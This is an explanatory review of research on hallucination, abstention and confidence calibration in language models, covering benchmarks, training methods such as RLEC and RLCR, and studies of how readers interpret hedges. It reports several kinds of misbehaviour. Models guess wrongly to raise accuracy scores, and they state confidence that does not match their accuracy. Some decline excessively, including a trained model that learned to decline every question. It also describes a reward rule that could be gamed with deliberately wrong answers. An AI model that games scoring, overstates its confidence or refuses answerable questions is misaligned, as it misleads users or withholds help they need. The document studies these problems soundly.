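On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. Ranking the two models by accuracy alone would favour o4-mini, although it made almost four times as many errors.

When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, its correct answers rose to 21.8% and its errors to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, so it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. By declining, it had missed correct answers to about 6% of all questions.

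In early 2026 Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple way to reduce errors in four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, compared its answers and declined if they disagreed. The table gives percentages of all questions. The error rates are calculated from the published accuracy and net scores, so rounding may put them off by a point.

| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
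|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

In all four models, the check removed far more wrong answers than right ones but lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. Repeated sampling cannot catch the errors that remained, because the model judged its two answers consistent.

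When the question stated the penalty for errors, the check improved every model's score, even when that penalty was zero. The zero-penalty result is less impressive because the researchers changed the method for it, having the model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining.

This evidence does not establish that test scores cause hallucinations. Naboulsi points out that the 2025 paper names both a lack of knowledge and a reward for guessing as causes but doesn't separate their effects by experiment. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a web article about the paper, says that tests set the wrong incentives but do not directly cause hallucinations. The 2026 experiment supports this weaker claim by showing that accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look bad. It does not show how often developers have rejected a safeguard for that reason.

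The incentive to guess is stronger when developers use a test for training as well as measurement, because the model is then trained directly on a reward that scores "I don't know" as a failure. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes this point about GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It adds that the argument is stronger for multiple-choice tests, where a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. By contrast, a blind guess at a birthday is right once in 365 attempts, so a model gains little from guessing unless it has some relevant knowledge.

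Better models and web search help, but they don't eliminate the problem, because searches fail and some questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it. A test that counts only right answers still rewards guessing in those cases.

The strongest practical objection to open rubrics is that users rarely state a penalty for errors. A model that declines well when a prompt includes "errors cost 3 points" may still guess when a question about a lift needs the same care. Open rubrics therefore test whether a model can control its guessing when the penalty is stated, but not whether it can judge the stakes when it isn't. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this objection, and also that sorting responses into right, wrong and declined has no category for an answer like "sometime in autumn".

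### What current models do

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual recall without web search and penalises wrong answers. Its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the rule above with t = 0.5. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, published the first results that November. Even the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they were wrong nearly as often as they were right.

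Scores have risen a lot since then. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67, so it must have answered about 12% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so easier questions can't explain the improvement.

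The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right:

wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined).

For Fable this is roughly 12/21, or 57%, so when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than not. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, at 4%, so it was wrong on at most 4% of all questions. But it can't have answered more than about two thirds correctly, because its net score would then have put it among the top three entries, all of which are settings of Fable.

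A system can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, since a program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%, close behind the Gemini models.

Whether Fable's behaviour or Gemini's is better depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With 79% right and 12% wrong, Fable would score 67 at a penalty of 1 point per error, 43 at 3 points and −29 at 9 points. A model with 60% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate would be wrong on 1.6% of questions and would score about 58, 55 and 46 at the same penalties. Fable might decline more often if the question stated a higher penalty, but earlier models didn't do so enough. In the 2026 experiment, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, worse than if they had declined every question, even though the prompt explained the scoring.

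Older models show that willingness to decline is partly separate from knowledge. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each accurately described 38.8% of the subjects in the test. Llama made errors on 30.0% and declined the rest, while Gemma made errors on 58.7%. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions, which the paper considers excessive. But some of those refusals may have been sensible. To find out, researchers would have to make the models guess and count the correct guesses, as the SimpleQA experiment did for GPT-5-mini.

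These tests of recall use questions that have known answers. A model also needs to recognise when a question has no answer. Most of the models that were given contradictory tables about fictional people seldom did so. A good score on one kind of test doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

### Training a model to follow a confidence target

The simplest way to train a model to decline is to penalise wrong answers. A method called TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. With these scores, answering is better on average than declining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, so a hospital that wanted a threshold of 90% would have to train another model.

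*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a single model to follow whatever confidence target the user chooses. The method, RLEC, puts a target p in each training question and tells the model to answer only if it is at least that confident, and otherwise to write "I am not sure". The model writes eight responses to each question. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses p/(1 − p), as in the threshold rule.

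The training procedure then subtracts the average score of the eight responses from each score. It makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

An earlier method, ERT, used the same points but failed to teach models to respond to the target. After subtracting the average from each of the eight scores, it also divided by their standard deviation, a common step that keeps the size of the changes steady. Suppose four responses are wrong and four decline. At a target of 0.5, wrong responses score −1 and declining scores 0, so subtracting the average of −0.5 gives −0.5 and 0.5. At a target of 0.9, the scores are −9 and 0, and subtracting the average gives −4.5 and 4.5. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.5 in the first case and 4.5 in the second, turns both pairs into −1 and 1. The model therefore receives the same training signal whether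 the user wanted 50% or 90% confidence.

RLEC leaves out the division. That creates a new problem, because questions with high targets now produce such large changes that they can drown out the others and make training unstable. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the points for a question by

(1 − p)ᵇ,

where b rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training. Early on, the large penalties teach the model to tell targets apart, and later the smaller ones keep training stable. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change when answering pays, so the threshold remains p.

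The method worked on a model with 4 billion parameters. As the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% the user had asked for.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many right answers are lost by raising the target. At the low target the model answered about 81% of questions, getting about 55% of all questions right and 26% wrong. At the high target it got about 41% right and 10% wrong. Raising the target removed about 16 wrong answers and 14 right ones per 100 questions. Declining a question it would have got right wasn't always a mistake, since the model should decline at 60% confidence when the user wants 90%. But a user who didn't need that much certainty would lose a lot of good answers.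 The trade was better at low targets on competition mathematics, where many wrong answers disappeared and the number of right ones hardly changed.

RLEC did much worse on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a version of the factual test above, the larger, 30-billion-parameter model could answer only 8.3% of the questions correctly. Its average score across targets, with penalties, was −0.132, which was better than the −0.309 of a model with ordinary training but worse than the zero it would have scored by always declining. The model had apparently learned to recognise doubtful calculations better than gaps in its knowledge. This may be partly because RLEC's training questions were mathematics problems and questions to answer from supplied paragraphs.

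Another method, RLCR, has the model state a confidence c with each answer and rewards it with

y − (c − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which a model minimises on average by stating its true chance of being right. The y in front matters too. Without it, a model could earn full marks by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. A separate rule then hides answers whose confidence is below the user's target. Averaged over the eight tests, RLCR had the better score in the smaller model and RLEC in the larger one. He and colleagues trained each version only once, so neither difference is strong evidence that one method is better.

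*KARL* (2026) reports that several earlier methods for training models to decline made them do so more often but significantly reduced their accuracy. In one set-up, a model that rarely succeeded early in training quickly learned to decline every question because declining was safer than trying. It then had no right answers to learn from. *CalibraRL* (2026), a method for answering from supplied documents, is therefore designed to discourage unnecessary refusals as well as errors.

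### What laboratories ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the ranking allows declining to score anything in between. Under the threshold rule, that score is the confidence a model needs before it answers, so a model that answers at 5% confidence and one that declines at 95% could both be following the guideline.

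Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. This requires calibration, but doesn't specify how confident the model must be before it answers.

An older proposal comes closer to setting a threshold. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggested a standard for AI systems against "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are "unacceptably likely to be false" when the system could feasibly have known this. A well-supported statement can turn out false without being negligent. Somebody still has to decide what risk is unacceptable, and a single figure for every subject would be either too strict for questions about acronyms or too lax for questions about lifts. The standard also covers only what a system says,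 so it would not penalise a model for withholding a correct, well-supported answer.

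## Do a model's words of doubt match its actual uncertainty?

"Sotorasib probably targets KRAS G12C" is a well-judged answer only if "probably" matches the chance that the answer is right and the reader understands the word the same way. The answer's internal confidence is the probability the model assigns to it, or the share of repeated answers that agree with it. Its expressed confidence is the level of certainty conveyed by its wording or a stated percentage. Its perceived confidence is how likely a reader thinks it is to be right.

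Any two of these can differ. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, illustrate a gap between internal and perceived confidence with a multiple-choice question. The correct answer is A, but the model gives C a probability of 0.46 and writes an explanation for it. A reader who sees only the explanation puts the probability that C is correct at 0.95.

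A model's stated confidence can differ from its internal confidence. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had Gemma 4 31B rate its confidence from 0 to 100 on a hard multiple-choice test. It chose 100 for more than 98% of its answers, although every model in that comparison got fewer than half the questions right. Its internal probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, with an AUROC of at least 0.62.

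Readers can also read more into a confidence label than it means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight regular AI users. One took "very confident" to mean that the system had already verified its answer and that there was no need to check it.

### Two measures of calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups by confidence. For each group it takes the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring the sign. It then averages these differences, giving larger groups more weight:

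ECE = (n₁/N) × |a₁ − c₁| + (n₂/N) × |a₂ − c₂| + …

Here N is the total number of answers, n₁ is the number in the first group, a₁ is the share of them that are right, and c₁ is their average confidence.

Suppose system A gives ten answers. It is 90% confident in five of them and gets three right. It is 60% confident in the other five and also gets three right. Then

ECE = 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.15.

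The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, treats each answer separately. At 90% confidence a right answer costs 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. At 60% the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. System A therefore scores

(3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.285.

The table compares it with two other systems that also get six answers out of ten right. Lower is better on both measures.

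| System | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on five answers, 60% on the other five | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| B | 60% on all ten answers | 0 | 0.24 |
| C | 80% on the six right answers, 30% on the four wrong ones | 0.24 | 0.06 |

System B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. System C has the worst ECE, yet a user could identify every error from its confidence alone. A low ECE is therefore of little use without a second measure, such as the Brier score or AUROC.

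### Where the mismatch arises

*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) found a large mismatch between how assertive models sound and how accurate they are. Later studies compared several ways of getting a confidence level from the same model, which helps locate the problem.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four measures of confidence in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. The probabilities that the models gave to the answer letters were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between ten repeated answers, hedges in the models' own words, and finally stated percentages. When stating percentages, the models favoured multiples of five. They also sometimes stated a confidence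 below 25% in an answer chosen from four options, which makes no sense because the most probable option must have a probability of at least 25%.

The order changed when the models gave longer answers, without options to choose from. Their hedges were then better calibrated than the average probability of their words, but both were poor, with an ECE of 0.490 for the hedges and 0.537 for the probabilities. A word can be improbable just because there are many ways to phrase the same fact, so these probabilities partly measure fluency.

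Kumaran's experiment suggests that a model's stated confidence reflects whether it will later give its answer to a user more than whether the answer is right. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". In four models that answered without reasoning first, internal probabilities predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Stated confidence usually predicted the later decision much better than it predicted correctness. With verbal labels, the AUROC for the decision was 0.05 to 0.26 higher than the AUROC for correctness.

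That difference alone proves little. If a model declined whenever its stated confidence fell below some level, stated confidence would predict the decision very well even if it were only a rough estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that internal probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision but was almost unrelated to whether the answer was right. It may be a separate signal or just noise that also affects the decision. Either way, a stated "90%" partly reflects how likely the model is to commit to its answer. Stated confidence had the same weakness in four reasoning models.

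### Does a hedge keep one meaning?

A model could use "perhaps" differently from people and still be informative, as long as it used the word consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets for this consistency. They measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence by the share of the model's other answers that did not contradict that sentence. They then took the average confidence across all sentences containing "perhaps" as the word's meaning for that model on that dataset.

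The table shows how far these averages were from the model's confidence in new sentences with the same phrase, first on the same dataset and then on a different one. The last two columns show how well the ranking of phrases from least to most confident carried over between datasets, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The first includes "no hedge" as one of the phrases, and the second leaves it out.

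| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, different dataset | Ranking match | Ranking match, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

In four of these five models, much of the apparent consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. A user of Qwen3-32B can learn something from whether the model hedges, but much less from which hedge it uses.

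A low error can also be misleading. Gemini-3.1-Pro's error rose only from 0.08 to 0.12 on a different dataset, while GPT-5's rose from 0.11 to 0.26. But Gemini's phrases all stood for nearly the same level of confidence, with a standard deviation of only 8% of the average. That may be the main reason they kept their meanings across datasets.

### How models' hedges differ from people's

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared models' hedges with people's. They drew on earlier psychological studies to compile a table of the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. In the table, "impossible" is 0, "toss-up" is 0.50 and "definite" is 0.99. They then asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to express their uncertainty in words and used the table to convert those words into numbers.

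The human values predicted the models' errors better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. With GPT-4o on science questions, they beat semantic entropy by 5.6 percentage points of AUROC. On school maths problems, GPT-4o's hedges predicted its errors worse than chance. When models used words like "possible", they were also often much less uncertain about the answer than a person using the same word would be.

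Duan and colleagues therefore built VOCAL, a program that learns a separate table for each model, giving each phrase a value based on how often the answers that use it are right. Suppose a model is right in 55% of the answers it calls "very likely". VOCAL would give the phrase a value of about 0.55, while the IPCC scale defines it as at least 90%. For rare phrases, VOCAL also uses the values of phrases with similar meanings. The tables worked about as well as methods that need several answers to each question.

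This helps a program that can look up the value, but a person who reads "very likely" will still think the answer is very likely to be right. Liu and Cohan's results also suggest that a table learned on one kind of question may be wrong for another.

Choosing the right words is a smaller problem when a strong model is given the probability. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models 100 simulated estimates of the risk of an event, such as a flood. The models had to describe how likely the event was with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrase for the same estimates and scored 0.96 out of 1 for putting the phrases in the right order. On average, its choices were within 0.08 of the probabilities experts assign to the phrases. Most of the other models were off by 0.24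 to 0.41 and tended to make events sound too likely.

The models also had to say how certain each prediction was, and GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 on this task. That score is probably too low, because the scoring penalised models for leaving phrases unused. The estimates had a standard deviation of at most about 7 percentage points, so phrases such as "completely uncertain" rarely fitted. When the researchers scored certainty by the actual spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4 scored 0.57.

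### What changes across languages

Terranova and colleagues collected about 5,000 judgements from native speakers of seven languages, who read answers written by GPT-5 mini and gave a lower and an upper limit for how confident each one sounded. The average range was 39% to 61% in English, 34% to 60% in Japanese and 47% to 69% in Italian. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to the most doubtful phrases, while Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most confident ones. Only seven to ten people judged each language, and the phrases were not exact translations, so some of the differences may come from the phrases rather than the readers. The models' confidence was better calibrated in English than in any other language except French, where the difference was not significant.

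Models hedge more in some languages than in others, as people do. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) instructed GPT-4o to include a phrase of certainty or uncertainty in its answers. The model used a weak phrase such as "I think" in 59% of its Japanese answers, and a strong one in 42% of its English answers and 80% of its Mandarin answers. In English, 11% of the strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 18% in Mandarin.

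More hedging does not necessarily protect readers. In a second experiment, bilingual people read hard geography questions in English and in French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each of the three languages. They saw only the start of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on weakly worded answers more often in Japanese than in English, perhaps because Japanese speakers hedge so often out of politeness that a hedge signals little doubt.

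Rathi and colleagues multiply the rate of reliance by the rate of error to estimate how often a reader would accept a wrong answer given in strong words. For GPT-4o this is

0.663 × 0.113 ≈ 7.5% in English and 0.789 × 0.149 ≈ 11.7% in Japanese.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones make fewer errors, but the difference between readers does not depend on the model.

### Rewriting an answer to fit its confidence

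*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to repair the wording after a model has answered. The method starts with building a lexicon of hedges. One language model lists phrases ranging from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt". Another puts each phrase into 20 sentences that nobody can check, such as "The neighbour is home", so that only the wording matters. Three small models then rate how confident each sentence sounds, three times each, which gives up to 180 ratings per phrase. The lexicon records the average rating and how closely the ratings agree.

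Suppose a user asks where a chemist studied. The system then goes through four steps:

1. It has the model answer 20 times and groups the answers by meaning. If 14 say Vienna, the internal confidence in Vienna is 0.7.
2. It corrects this figure using questions with known answers. With m for the confidence, the corrected log odds are w × log(m / (1 − m)) + b, where w and b are the numbers that best fit the known answers. If the model tends to be overconfident, w might be 1 and b might be −0.85, which lowers 0.7 to 0.5.
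3. It finds the 30 phrases in the lexicon with average ratings closest to 0.5. From these it picks the five whose ratings have the most similar spread as well.
4. It gives these phrases to a language model, which rewrites "The chemist studied in Vienna" as something like "The chemist may have studied in Vienna".

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on five open models and three sets of questions. It reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% when the correction came from the same set of questions, and by 30% to 62% when it came from a different set. It also did better than asking the models to hedge when uncertain and than a version of it without the lexicon.

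These are large improvements, but models rather than people judged the rewritten answers. The same three models had rated the lexicon, so the method was tested against the judges it had learned from. Their ratings of common hedges did agree well with human ratings, with a correlation of 0.85. Like other methods based on repeated answers, this one misses errors that the model makes every time.

### How readers respond to hedges

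Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 participants in the United States to each judge how likely 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o were to be right. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers better, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out most of that information.

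In a second experiment, 179 of the participants read answers beginning "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each stronger phrase raised their confidence. The Bayes factors were above 100, meaning the results were over 100 times more probable if the wording mattered than if it did not.

The researchers also varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations (median 64 to 115 words) made people more confident than short ones (24 to 34 words) did, with a Bayes factor of 25, and short ones made them more confident than a bare answer with a hedge. The extra text did not help people spot errors, as the AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

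*Personalized to Persuade* (2026), by contrast, found that the length of a chatbot's answers did not predict how far users were persuaded. But the experiment did not set out to vary length. Tailoring the answers to the user added only 21 words and also made them easier to read. Steyvers and colleagues changed the length deliberately, so their result is better evidence that length alone can raise confidence.

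When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which a low, medium or high confidence phrase happened to match the model's internal probability, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because most of them didn't know enough to find a better answer after doubting the model's. They might have done better with a search engine.

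Hedges are much less useful when some of them fall on correct contributions. In an experiment described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI partner's wrong contributions. When the researchers, who knew which contributions were wrong, hedged all the wrong ones and no others, acceptance of those fell to 34%, and acceptance of the correct ones did not change significantly. When the AI's own uncertainty determined the hedges, 13 of the 42 fell on correct contributions. Acceptance fell by 16 percentage points for the hedged errors and by 18 for correct contributions, but neither change was statistically significant.

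Marking the uncertain parts of an answer may even backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty on pieces of words made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at finding its errors. When the markings were on the relations between things in the answer, people clicked fewer links and searched the web less, as if the markings were a substitute for checking.

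The largest of these experiments found only small effects. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. About 4,100 of them also saw high or low confidence expressed as a percentage (such as "85%" or "30%"), a label or a sentence. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 when the confidence shown was high and 3.62 when it was low. The difference was about 0.16 standard deviations, even though a rating of "30%", taken at face value, means the answer is probably wrong.

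The design may explain why the effect was much weaker than in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. Their participants saw 40 answers and could compare "I am sure" with "I am not sure". Someone who sees a single rating has nothing to compare it with and no record of how often such ratings are right. Learning the correct answer had a far larger effect. Trust differed by 1.9 standard deviations between right and wrong answers, and it fell further after an error if the chatbot had shown high confidence.

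### Numbers or words?

The main advantage of percentages is that anyone with the correct answers can check their calibration. To check "probably" in the same way, a reader must first decide what range of probabilities it covers. Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact.

A model can produce a figure like "85%" in the same way as any other text, so that exactness can be false. In Terranova and colleagues' comparison, such numbers were the least reliable signal. Interviewees also understood the number in ways that are very different for an answer with ten claims. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source.

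Words of doubt are natural and suggest less precision than percentages, and in the same comparison models' hedges were also better calibrated than their percentages. But the typical English-speaking reader took each phrase to cover a range of 23 percentage points, and the ranges varied between readers.

In the large experiment, people trusted a chatbot that gave percentages slightly less than one that gave labels, by 0.13 standard deviations. This is no reason to prefer labels, because a good indicator should lower trust in wrong answers, and many of the answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose five times too high.

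A developer who has measured how often a system is right can combine a verbal hedge with a percentage, as in "This is probably right. About 70% of answers like this one have been correct." Warren and colleagues did not test the two together, so we don't know how well readers would use such a sentence. Without such measurements, a hedge is more honest than a number, and it is more useful if it comes with the reason for the doubt. For example, "This may work, but the only study I found had 24 patients" gives readers something to check, whatever probability they attach to "may".
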